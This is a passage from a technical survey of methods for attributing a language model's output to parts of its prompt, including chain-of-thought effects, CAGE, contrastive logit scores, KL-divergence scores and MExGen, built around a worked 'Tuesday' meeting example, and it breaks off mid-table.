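$$\ln\frac{p(a\mid x,c)}{p(a\mid x',c')}=\underbrace{\ln\frac{p(a\mid x,c)}{p(a\mid x',c)}}_{\text{direct}}+\underbrace{\ln\frac{p(a\mid x',c)}{p(a\mid x',c')}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

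If the model without the note would write "I can't see a date" and then guess among three days, the direct term is 0.01 nats and the indirect term is 1.08. Teacher forcing with the original prefix measures only the direct term. Measuring the indirect term requires $c'$, which the model must generate from the altered prompt and which may vary between samples.

Making the prefix eligible doesn't solve the problem. Suppose "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.98 with either the note or the model's sentence about it, and one third with neither. The Shapley value then gives each of them 0.54 nats. This is far more than 0.01, but this split counts the sentence as an independent source of the day, even though the model wrote it only because of the note.

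A part of the prompt can influence the answer through the model's reasoning even when the reasoning contains no phrase like "the note says", so this indirect influence can be hard to spot by reading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimated the direct and indirect effects of hints that pointed to one of several answer options. The hints had a clear indirect effect even when the reasoning never mentioned them.

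The prefix also tends to matter more as a response gets longer. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, traced the centred logit of each token in Qwen3-4B's answers back to internal features at earlier positions. They compared how much of the attribution came from the original question and from the answer so far. Most came from the question at first, but the two shares were about equal by the 25th token, and by the 30th the answer so far accounted for 55%.

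Some of this growth is expected, since each new token adds another token that can receive attribution while the question stays the same length. In a related analysis, Cho and colleagues found that the question's influence declined slowly, with total attribution to it at the 31st token still more than half its peak. The source shares come from five answers to each of 40 questions, so they are weak evidence about reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens.

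The same study compared the features behind different tokens of one answer. Neighbouring tokens relied on similar features, but tokens more than about ten apart had no more overlap than tokens from different answers to the same question. Attributing a single token is therefore a poor substitute for attributing a long span.

### Scoring the reasoning as well

A simple way to credit the note is to include the reasoning in the target continuation. The output score becomes $\ln p(c,a\mid x)$, the log-probability of the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose that removing the note lowers the probability of "The note says Tuesday" from 0.5 to 0.01. That adds 3.91 nats to the 0.01 nats from the final token, so the note's total score is 3.92 nats. Liang and colleagues use this approach in DeltaTrace, treating the reasoning and the answer as one fixed response. It takes no more forward passes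 than scoring the answer alone, because teacher forcing already includes the reasoning tokens in each pass.

The drawback is that this explains why the model wrote the whole text, including parts that had nothing to do with the answer. If an instruction about style adds 0.05 nats to each of 500 reasoning tokens, it scores 25 nats and outranks the note. Similarly, if the model spends a paragraph on an idea that it then drops, the prompt sentence that led to the idea gets full credit, even if the answer would have been the same without that paragraph. Using the whole span as a substitute for the answer assumes that every reasoning token matters equally to it.

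### Passing credit back through the response

A better approach would be to weight each piece of reasoning by how much the answer relied on it. Walker and Ewetz do this with CAGE, a method from December 2025 that can build on any attribution method for single tokens. It works as follows:

1. Attribute each generated token to all the tokens before it, both in the prompt and in the response. This gives a table with one row per generated token.
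2. Set all negative scores to zero and divide each row by its sum, so that the row adds up to 1. The result is a graph in which an arrow from an earlier token to a later one carries the earlier token's share of the credit.
3. Pass on the credit that falls on generated tokens. If the answer gives 60% of its credit to an earlier sentence, and that sentence gives 75% of its own to the note, the note receives 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% by this route.
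4. Add up all routes from each prompt token to the output, and sum over the output tokens if there are several.

If $A$ is the table of shares, with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens, all the routes together are

$$A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $A^k$ contains the routes with $k$ steps. The sum is finite because every arrow points forward in the text. In the end, the prompt tokens hold all the credit for each output token, and their shares add up to 1.

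In the note example, with sentences instead of tokens, suppose that leave-one-out gives these scores:

| Sentence explained | Note | Question | "The note says Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The note says Tuesday" | 3.91 nats (75%) | 1.30 nats (25%) | – |
| "Tuesday" | 0.01 nats (20%) | 0.01 nats (20%) | 0.03 nats (60%) |

Without the passing step, the note and the question each score 0.01 nats for the final answer. Adding that step gives the note 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 65% of the credit and the question 35%.

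Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five base methods on four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They compared it with direct attribution, which uses the same scores but ignores those that fall on the response. One task used school math problems to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They measured coverage, the fraction of the original sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE had better coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. In deletion tests on this and two other tasks, it beat direct attribution in all 120 comparisons, with average gains of 11% to 16%. The table shows some results for Llama 3 8B. ReAGent, one of the base methods, replaces sentences with text that another model predicts.

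| Base method | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | RISE on MoreHopQA, direct | RISE on MoreHopQA, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| ReAGent | 0.309 | 0.472 | 0.358 | 0.319 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.474 | 0.412 |

The coverage results are weaker evidence than they look, because an attribution that gives every sentence the same share can get a perfect score. This happens whenever the irrelevant sentences don't outnumber the original ones, since each original sentence still gets at least half of its fair share. Passing credit along many routes tends to spread it out, which could raise coverage without making the attribution more accurate. The deletion tests don't have this flaw, and winning 120 out of 120 by luck would be unlikely, although some of the margins were as small as 0.184 against 0.185.

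### What CAGE assumes

CAGE discards negative influence, so if a sentence such as "Ignore the note" made the answer less likely, it would get no credit, the same as an irrelevant sentence. Walker and Ewetz did this because negative numbers flip signs when multiplied along a route and can cancel out real influence.

Making every row sum to 1 also removes the units, so the final shares can't be converted back into nats. In the note example, the scores for the final answer total 0.05 nats, while those for the sentence before it total 5.21. After normalisation both rows count equally, so small and possibly noisy differences determine how the answer's credit is divided. Even if the model would have given the same answer to any prompt, CAGE would still divide 100% of the credit among the prompt tokens.

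The researchers tested both choices on 100 MoreHopQA examples with Qwen 3 8B. With leave-one-out as the base method, CAGE had a RISE of 0.186 (lower is better), compared with 0.241 for direct attribution. Without normalisation, CAGE's RISE was 0.212, and keeping the negative scores as well raised it to 0.214. So nearly half of the benefit depended on normalising the rows, at least for this base method. For a method that combines attention with Integrated Gradients, dropping the normalisation made almost no difference (0.346 instead of 0.351).

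Third, CAGE assumes that influence passes through a sentence in fixed proportions. Suppose the prompt also contains the instruction "Always name your source", which led the model to write "The note says". The answer relied on the model's sentence only for the day, but CAGE would still pass part of the credit to the instruction. Working with single tokens reduces this problem, because "says" and "Tuesday" then have separate rows, but takes more computation. The tests of CAGE used whole sentences.

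Other recent methods differ in how far they trace influence. Yuan and colleagues argue that tracing only a few steps gives too much credit to the intermediate reasoning and too little to the original evidence, which in their case is often part of an image. Their method therefore also adds up influence along all direct and indirect routes.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces claims through long conversations between a user, a model and the tools it calls. In one example, an airline's assistant promises a full refund from travel insurance. Ordinary attribution gives the highest score to the message that confirms the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance. Their method takes up to three of the highest-scoring earlier messages, explains each in turn, and repeats this until it reaches something from the user or the system prompt. If it reaches a tool's result, it moves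 to the message in which the model called the tool. In the example, it finds the user's statement about a health problem and the user ID that led to the insurance record.

Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. We should expect a large gain, because the benchmark's correct answers lie several steps back and ordinary attribution takes only one. Still, the result shows how much a single step can miss in a long conversation. After the first step, Tang and colleagues explain each earlier message as a whole, so here too, the sources of parts that didn't matter can receive credit.

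### What the model would have written without the note

Scoring the whole span and passing credit back both work with text the model has already written. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) call attributions within a single fixed text local. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one part of the prompt or the reasoning at a time and records how the average log-probability per token changes in every later part. One forward pass covers all the later parts, so the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of parts. Unlike CAGE's scores, these keep their signs, but each measures a direct effect with the rest of the text held fixed. Wei and colleagues contrast this with resampling, in which the model writes its reasoning again. Resampling takes much more compute, but it can show how a change affects the range of texts the model might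 write.

The difference matters when the model could have reached the same answer without the note. Suppose the prompt also contains a calendar that gives the meeting as Tuesday. If the note were removed, the model would write "The calendar says Tuesday" and give the same answer. But "The note says Tuesday" is still improbable when there is no note, so the note could keep its score of 3.92 nats for the whole span. CAGE would probably also credit the note most, because removing the calendar hardly changes the probability of a sentence about the note. These results correctly describe how the model reached its answer this time. To find out whether the answer depended on the note, we would have to remove the note and let the model respond again.

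## Comparing the output with an alternative or with the whole distribution

A reader who asks why the model wrote "Tuesday" often has another answer in mind, perhaps the Monday in their own calendar. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi et al., 2021) starts from a finding in social science that people usually explain an event (the fact) by contrasting it with something that didn't happen (the foil). For example, one true cause of a company hiring a candidate is that the candidate applied. But this doesn't explain why the company hired the candidate rather than rejecting them, since it could not have rejected someone who never applied. Similarly, a degree that two candidates both hold doesn't explain why the company chose one over the other.

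### The logit difference

For a single step of text generation, the contrastive score is the raw logit of the produced token $y$ minus that of the foil $f$. Both logits contain the same normaliser, which cancels:

$$z_t(y)-z_t(f)=\ln p_t(y)-\ln p_t(f)=\ln\frac{p_t(y)}{p_t(f)}$$

The score is therefore in nats, and adding the same constant to every logit, which makes a single raw logit unreliable, doesn't change it. In the Tuesday example, "Tuesday" leads "Monday" by 5 − 2 = 3 nats with the full prompt. The lead falls to 0 without sentence A and stays at 3 without sentence B, so leave-one-out attributes 3 nats to A and 0 to B.

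The log-probability of "Tuesday" gave A only 1.03 nats. The other 1.97 come from "Monday", whose probability A lowers from 0.333 to 0.047.

Log-probability averages contrasts with every token in the vocabulary, while a foil selects one of them. The choice can change which sentence comes first:

| Question | A (the meeting is on Tuesday) | B (answer in few words) |
|---|---|---|
| Why "On" rather than "It"? | 1.0 | 3.0 |
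| Why "On" rather than "Sorry"? | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Why "Tuesday" rather than "Monday"? | 3.0 | 0 |
| Why "Tuesday" rather than "Friday"? | 4.0 | 0 |

B explains why the model used the short form, and A explains most of why it answered instead of apologising. The log-probability of "On" does not separate these two questions.

Jacovi and colleagues measure the same contrast as a probability, $p(y)/(p(y)+p(f))$, which ignores all other candidates. For "Tuesday" against "Monday", it is 0.953 with the full prompt and 0.5 without A. This probability always rises with the logit difference, so leave-one-out ranks the prompt parts in the same order on both scales.

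### Tests with grammar and with readers

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought the idea to language models. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary gradient explanation attributes the prediction mostly to the word just before it, "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing". When the foil is "crying", the explanation attributes the prediction to "dog", and when the foil is "walking", to "stop".

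"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" adapts three methods by replacing the model's output for the target token with that output minus the output for an alternative token, the foil. Erasure applies leave-one-out to this difference. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient of the difference with respect to an input token's embedding by the embedding itself. Gradient norm takes the length of that gradient.

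To check the results, they used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical choice, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A rule for each grammatical pattern marks the earlier word that settles the choice, here "Katherine". The measure is mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a marked word always has the highest score. These are the averages over the 11 patterns with published results:

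| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Random scores reached 0.57 on both models because the sentences are short. Contrast helped every method on average, but most of the gains were modest, and several ordinary methods did no better than chance.

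The averages also hide large differences between patterns. With gradient × input on GPT-2, contrast raised the measure from 0.47 to 0.79 for choices like "herself" or "himself", but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.51 for choices like "this mouse" or "this mice". Without contrast, the method tends to credit the preceding word regardless of which choice is being explained, and in "this mouse" the preceding word is the evidence. With an adjective in between, as in "this upset child", contrast raised the measure from 0.35 to 0.45. Yin and Neubig found that for most methods, contrast helped more when the evidence was further from the prediction.

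They also collected 4,000 answers from ten graduate students in machine learning, who guessed which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Ordinary explanations raised their accuracy to 64.0% with gradient × input and 63.1% with erasure, while contrastive explanations raised it to 65.6% and 64.6%. The advantage of contrast is about 1.5 percentage points and is borderline significant (p = 0.05). When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, accuracy stayed near 50% in every condition. Contrast had a larger effect on how useful the students found the explanations. They called 65% of the contrastive erasure explanations useful, compared with 47% of the ordinary ones.

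A year later, in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) split the logit difference into contributions without using gradients or erasure. Each component of the model adds a definite amount to the difference, so they could calculate how much each attention layer adds when it reads from each earlier position.

A position inside the model mixes information from several input tokens, so the fuller method, ALTI-Logit, also estimates how much each token contributes to each position. Suppose two positions add 10 and 4 to the next word's logit, and the input token "upon" makes up half of the first position and a quarter of the second. ALTI-Logit then attributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 logits to "upon".

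On several small models, both versions matched the marked words better than the gradient and erasure methods did. Tracking the mixture helped most when the evidence was far away. But the shares don't sum to the whole logit difference, because they leave out what the feed-forward layers add.

All these grammar tests assume that the model relies on the word a linguist would point to. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of the patterns because that assumption was doubtful. In "Many people have", for example, both "Many" and "people" show that the verb must be plural, and a model could use either.

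### Phrases and families of tokens

When the alternative is longer than one token, the score becomes a difference between two sequence log-probabilities:

$$\ln p(y\mid x)-\ln p(y'\mid x)$$

Teacher forcing gives both terms, but it requires scoring two texts for every altered prompt. Raw logits are no longer enough, because once the texts diverge, their later tokens have different prefixes and the normalisers don't cancel. Any tokens the texts share at the start contribute nothing to the difference. With "On Monday" as the foil for "On Tuesday", A again scores 3.0 and B scores 0, even though the score now covers the whole response.

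The foil could also be "It is on Tuesday". Suppose the model continues "It" with "is on Tuesday" with probability 0.9, which falls to 0.3 without sentence A. A then scores 0.93 and B scores 3.00. The foil "On Monday" tests which sentence supplied the fact, while "It is on Tuesday" tests which one led to the wording. The log-probability of the response gave the two sentences almost the same score because it reflected both the fact and the wording.

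Methods whose shares sum to a measured difference extend directly to this case. With DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues' method, one could attribute each text separately and subtract one set of shares from the other. The resulting differences would sum to the change in the contrast.

In other cases, the alternative is a decision that the model can express with several tokens. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four models to classify 768 patients' risk of diabetes as HIGH or LOW. The model might write "HIGH", "High" or "high", with or without a space in front, and each of these is a separate token. The researchers therefore sum the probabilities within each family of variants and attribute

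$$\ln\frac{\sum_{v\in \text{HIGH}}p(v\mid x)}{\sum_{v\in \text{LOW}}p(v\mid x)}$$

Summing probabilities weights each variant by how likely the model is to write it. The two families together held at least 98% of the probability in every run, so this contrast leaves almost nothing out. If the foil family contains every token except the chosen one, the contrast equals the log-odds of the chosen token.

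To find which prompt tokens mattered, Liu and colleagues multiplied the gradient of this score by the model's activations at each token. In the heatmaps for one patient, words such as "glucose" and the reading "148" strongly influenced the score. When the researchers added a sentence telling the model that a missed case and a false alarm were equally bad, "148" and "diabetes" moved from supporting HIGH towards supporting LOW. The heatmaps cover only this patient, so they illustrate the method but do not test it.

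Yin and Neubig's data suggest that the exact foil matters less within a family of related words. They explained GPT-2's predictions of common target words against 10,000 foils and grouped the foils that gave similar explanations. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other female pronouns. For "black", the other colours formed one group, and words such as "Asian" and "Italian" formed another. A researcher who wants to know why the model chose a colour could probably use any other common colour as the foil.

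### What a foil can distort

The analyst has to choose the foil, which can be hard for real errors. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributed the logit difference between a wrong token and a correct alternative in benchmark tasks, some with prompts of more than 12,000 tokens. The researchers used four language models to propose the first token at which each answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the proposals. The foil was the highest-ranked alternative that led to a correct answer when inserted. The researchers also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, making the wrong token more than 2.7 times as probable, because changes in numerical precision alone can move a logit by about 0.5.

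These strict rules left usable pairs for 17.0% of failures on GAIA2 (a set of tasks for AI agents), about 20% each on instruction following and coding, and 40.7% on mathematics problems. Even among these cases, Tan and colleagues found the attributions informative for some failures but not all. Many failures may have no single token whose replacement fixes the answer, in which case no token-level contrast describes the error.

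An implausible foil can also dominate the score. Suppose that removing B lowers the logit of "Sorry" from 0 to −6, as in the earlier example about centred logits. "On" then leads "Sorry" by 3 nats with the full prompt and by 7 without B, so B scores −4 even though it makes "On" far more likely. The negative score is correct if the question is why the model wrote "On" rather than "Sorry", but the model was very unlikely to write "Sorry" with or without B. Using the most likely alternative as the foil avoids most such cases.

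With longer foils, a difference in length can distort the score, because a longer text has more tokens for a prompt part to affect. If an instruction about style adds 0.05 nats to each token, it adds 10 nats to a response of 200 tokens but 1 nat to a foil of 20. The instruction would then score 9 nats even if it had nothing to do with the difference in content. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens in its text removes this effect, but the result is no longer the log of a probability ratio. Another common concern is that a long text has a lower log-probability than a short one, but this fixed gap cancels under leave-one-out.

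Differences in fluency cause a similar problem. If an analyst makes the foil by swapping one word and the sentence no longer reads properly, parts of the prompt that encourage good grammar get credit for the contrast. The safest foils differ from the response only in the point at issue, as "On Monday" differs from "On Tuesday".

Evidence that supports both options equally also scores 0 in a contrast. Suppose sentence A says "The meeting is on Monday or Tuesday", and the model gives each day a probability of 0.49, up from 0.33 without the sentence. The sentence scores 0 in the contrast between the days, although it raises the log-probability of "Tuesday" by 0.39 nats. Jacovi and colleagues want this result from a contrast, since the sentence can't explain why the model preferred one day, but the 0 doesn't mean that the model ignored the sentence.

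### Measuring the change in the whole distribution

When there is no obvious foil, we can compare all the next-token probabilities at once. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p$ is the next-token distribution with the original prompt and $q$ the distribution with an altered prompt, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence is a weighted average of leave-one-out scores, which measure how far each candidate token's log-probability falls when we alter the prompt. The weights are the tokens' original probabilities, and a rise counts as a negative fall. At step 2 of the Tuesday example, removing A lowers the log-probability of "Tuesday" by 1.03 nats and raises those of "Monday" and "Friday" by 1.97 and 2.97. With weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, the average fall is 0.82 nats. Removing B doesn't change the distribution at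 this step, so B scores 0.

The divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It also depends on their order, so A would score 1.30 if $p$ and $q$ were swapped.

*When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that skip part of their context to save computation, shows that the most likely token stays the same if the KL divergence is below $m^2/2$, where $m$ is the gap in probability between that token and the runner-up. For "Tuesday" the gap is 0.89, so it remains the most likely token after any change to the prompt that shifts the distribution by less than 0.40 nats.

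Another option is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

$$H(p)=-\sum_v p(v)\ln p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and largest when all are equally likely. At step 2 it is 0.27 nats with the full prompt and 1.10 without A, so A removes 0.82 nats of uncertainty. The KL divergence is also 0.82 nats here, but only because the distribution without A is uniform. If we replace A with "The meeting is on Monday" instead of deleting it, the model becomes just as sure of the wrong day. The entropy stays at 0.27, so A scores 0, while the KL divergence is 2.67 nats.

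Neither score shows what the prediction changed to. Suppose "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5. Removing one sentence raises the probability of "yes" to 0.9, and removing another lowers it to 0.1. Both removals shift the distribution by 0.51 nats, although the first sentence had been making "yes" less likely and the second had been making it more likely.

*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which compares a small model with the larger one that trains it, notes that the Jensen–Shannon divergence also discards the direction of the difference between $p$ and $q$. This measure averages the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their midpoint, so it is symmetric and never exceeds about 0.69 nats. A signed difference in log-probability keeps the direction.

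### Why the gradient is zero

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value work with the KL divergence as they do with any other score, but plain gradients fail. At the original prompt, the divergence from the original distribution is zero, its minimum. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at a minimum, so every prompt token would score zero, however important it was.

A small change in a logit shows what happens instead. If we raise the logit of "On" at step 1 by 0.1, the log-probability of "On" rises by 0.028 nats, and if we raise it by 0.2, it rises by 0.055, about twice as much. The KL divergence is 0.0010 for the smaller change and 0.0040 for the larger one, about four times as much. It grows with the square of the change, so a method has to measure its curvature. For small changes $\delta z_v$ in the logits,

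$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_{v\sim p}(\delta z_v)$$

where the variance weights each token by its probability. Adding the same number to every logit has no variance, so it counts for nothing, and changes to very unlikely tokens count for very little.

Curvature usually takes a lot of computation for a large network, because it involves second derivatives of every layer. *Jacobian Scopes* shows that these second derivatives vanish from the formula here, because they are multiplied by the gradient of the divergence, which is zero at the original prompt. The
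curvature then depends only on the first derivatives of the final hidden vector and on a matrix called the Fisher information, which follows directly from the output probabilities.

### Jacobian Scopes

As described earlier, the method differentiates $v^{\mathsf T}y$, where $y$ is the final hidden vector. A token's influence is the length of the resulting gradient. The paper uses three directions $v$, each of which gives a different output score:

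- Semantic Scope uses the direction for one chosen token, which makes the score that token's raw logit.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step changes the distribution most, as measured by the KL divergence.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, which makes the score the length of $y$.

Temperature Scope is named after the setting that makes a model's output more or less random. The logits are the length of the vector $y$ times a pattern. If the pattern stays the same, a longer $y$ makes the distribution sharper and lowers its entropy, so ranking tokens by length or by entropy gives the same order. But a real change to a prompt usually alters the pattern. Swapping Tuesday for Monday would alter it, and might not change the length at all.

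Fisher Scope is also an approximation. The full curvature is a sum over all directions, each needing its own backward pass, and the method keeps only the strongest. On Llama 3.2 1B, that direction accounted for about 37% of the total on average. Using up to 256 directions improved the attributions only slightly.

The researchers recommend the distribution-level scores when there is no single correct next token. They had Llama 3.2 3B translate Dante. When translating "mondo", the model gave nearly all the probability to "world", and the attribution pointed to "mondo". For the line "priegoti ch'a la mente altrui mi rechi", it spread the probability over several openings, each of which would lead to a different phrasing. A score for one of these openings would explain an arbitrary choice, so Fisher Scope was more useful here because it attributed the whole distribution to the source phrase.

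They zeroed out the most influential 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct final word. They tested six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 story passages from the LAMBADA benchmark and 1,000 German–English translations. The table shows the average falls for the three larger models, where a larger fall is better. The first column of results shows the better result from Integrated Gradients or gradient × input.

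| Model and task | Best established method | Target logit | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, stories | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, translation | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.55 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B, stories | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | 1.34 | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

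The better of the two distribution-level scores significantly beat the best established method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients clearly won on translation with Gemma 3 4B. When the researchers replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, one of their scores came first or tied for first in all 12, though on Gemma 3 1B the gradient methods were nearly indistinguishable.

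The distribution-level scores did surprisingly well, given that the test measures the probability of one particular word and these scores don't use that word. According to the paper, the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones that the model's likely predictions depend on most.

A simpler possible explanation is that some of the advantage comes from removing the free shift in the logits rather than from considering the whole distribution. In this test, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input were both applied to the target's raw logit, which Semantic Scope also uses. That logit depends on the shift, but the other two scores don't, because adding the same vector to every row of the model's output matrix shifts all logits equally without changing the Fisher information or $y$. A test against gradients of the target's log-probability would separate the two effects.

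The fairest comparison in the published results is between Fisher Scope and Semantic Scope, which differ only in the direction. Fisher Scope had the larger fall in all 12 combinations, but only by about 5% on average.

### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, avoid the zero gradient by masking each prompt token in turn and computing the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after. This is leave-one-out with the KL divergence as the output score. HETA then combines the result with two other quantities:

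$$\text{score}_i=M_i\,(0.5\,S_i+0.5\,I_i)$$

Here $I_i$ is the KL divergence. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the target token's log-probability with respect to token $i$, so it can detect an influence even where the gradient is close to zero. $M_i$ estimates how much information flows from token $i$ to the prediction through the attention layers. The $M_i$ sum to 1 over the tokens.

The final score is hard to interpret because it combines $I_i$, which concerns the whole distribution, with $S_i$, which concerns a single token. Only $I_i$ is in nats, so equal weights don't give the two terms equal influence. Multiplying by $M_i$ also gives a token with little measured attention flow a low score, even if masking it changes the prediction completely.

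In the published tests, HETA beat nine other methods by wide margins. One test used 2,000 paragraphs, each joining part of a story to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. The score was the share of attribution on important words in the science passage minus the share on important words in the story. HETA scored 4.80 on GPT-J, an older open model, and the next best method scored 3.60. Shares that sum to 1 can't differ by more than 1, so these scores must be on some other scale, and their size means little.

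Pramanik and colleagues also removed each part of HETA in turn, and each removal made the results worse. This supports including the KL term. However, they didn't try replacing it with the fall in the target token's log-probability, which can be computed from the same masked runs, so the tests don't show that using the whole distribution helped.

### From one step to a whole response

HETA and Jacobian Scopes both explain one next-token distribution. For a whole response, *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* gives the standard chain rule:

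$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,q_t(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the distributions over whole responses with the original and the altered prompt. The formula adds up the one-step divergences, averaged over the prefixes that the model would write from the original prompt. A researcher can estimate this by sampling several responses to the original prompt, feeding each response to the model once with each prompt, and averaging the summed divergences. Using only the response that the model actually wrote gives the divergence along that response and can miss changes along others.

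In the Tuesday example, removing A shifts the distribution by 0.38 nats at step 1 and by 0.82 at step 2. The step 2 shift is measured after "On", which has a probability of 0.705, so A's total is at least 0.38 + 0.705 × 0.82 = 0.97 nats. Responses that begin with "It" would add to this total, because they also have to name the day. Removing B shifts the distribution by 0.97 nats at step 1 and does not change it at step 2 after "On". B's 0.97 nats come almost entirely from moving probability between "On" and "It", two ways to begin the same answer.

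## Scoring what the answer says instead of its exact words

When a change to the prompt leads the model to give the same answer in different words, the log-probability of the original wording falls, and the drop is attributed to the changed part of the prompt. Because of this paraphrase problem, sentence B, which affects only the wording, scored slightly higher in nats than sentence A, which contains the answer.

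Rewording an answer can greatly change its probability under a real model, even when the meaning stays the same. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) compares the log-likelihood of answer options in multiple-choice tests with that of their best paraphrases. For a model with 1 billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the best paraphrase scored higher than the original by an average of 1.50 for correct options and 1.79 for wrong ones. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to factors of about 4.5 and 6. For comparison, removing A or B made "On Tuesday" about six times less likely. The typical effect of rewording is smaller than these figures suggest, because they use the best of several paraphrases.

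Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, object to token likelihoods because methods based on them can score a paraphrase as a loss of content.

### The expected score of a new response

The alternative is to let the model answer each altered prompt afresh and score what it writes. Let $g$ be a function that gives any text a number. The output score is the average of $g$ over the responses that the model might write:

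$$G(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}[g(y)]=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,g(y)$$

If $g$ is 1 for texts that pass some test and 0 for all others, $G(x)$ is the probability that the response passes. Under the strictest test, only the exact response "On Tuesday" passes, so $G(x)$ is the probability of the fixed continuation. Under a looser test, $G(x)$ is the sum of the probabilities of every wording that passes.

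In the Tuesday example, let $g$ be 1 if the response gives the day as Tuesday. We assume that "It is on Tuesday" is the only other way to say this, and that "Tuesday" is equally likely after either opening. The probability of answering Tuesday is then the probability of opening with "On" or "It", multiplied by the probability of "Tuesday" after the opening.

| Prompt | p(On) + p(It) | p(Tuesday) | Probability of answering Tuesday | Score of the removed sentence |
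|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.965 | 0.936 | 0.903 | – |
| Without A | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.681 |
| Without B | 0.958 | 0.936 | 0.897 | 0.006 |

A now gets nearly all the credit. B still gets 0.006 because the model is slightly more likely to open with "Sorry" when B is missing. Since $G$ is a probability here, we can also take its logarithm, which gives A 1.40 nats and B 0.007.

The function $g$ can also be a classifier's score. A developer who wants to know which instruction makes a chatbot hostile can use a classifier that rates hostility, instead of choosing one hostile reply to represent the behaviour, as scoring a fixed text would require. When Shilpika and colleagues used random decoding, they sampled 500 responses to each prompt but attributed only the most frequent one. An expected score would use all 500.

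A third choice for $g$ is similarity to the original response, which doesn't require the user to specify which fact matters. For any choice of $g$, regenerating the response includes the prompt's indirect influence through the model's reasoning, because the model regenerates its reasoning as well.

### MExGen

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared attributions based on a fixed text with attributions based on regenerated text. Their framework, MExGen, removes sentences, phrases or words from a document and can use any of these output scores:

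| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | Average log-probability per token of the original response |
| Embedding similarity | Cosine similarity between one vector for the new response and one for the original |
| BERTScore | How well the tokens of the two responses match, using vectors that reflect each token's context |
| BARTScore | Average log-probability that a second model gives the original response when it reads the new one |
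| SUMM | Much the same, with a summarisation model and log-odds, following code in the SHAP software library |
| Entailment | Log-odds that each response implies the other, according to a model trained to judge inferences |

Only the first score needs probabilities from the model under study. The others need its text and a second model.

The researchers had output probabilities for two small models, DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large. DistilBART summarised news articles from the XSUM dataset, and Flan-T5-Large answered questions about paragraphs from SQuAD, with 1,000 examples for each. They also ran Flan-UL2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct through an interface that returned only text. For the two small models, they measured how similarly each pair of scores ranked the parts of the input. The table shows the range of average Spearman correlations when they attributed the summaries with a linear surrogate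 and the answers with a local version of the Shapley value.

| Scores compared | DistilBART, summaries | Flan-T5-Large, answers |
|---|---|---|
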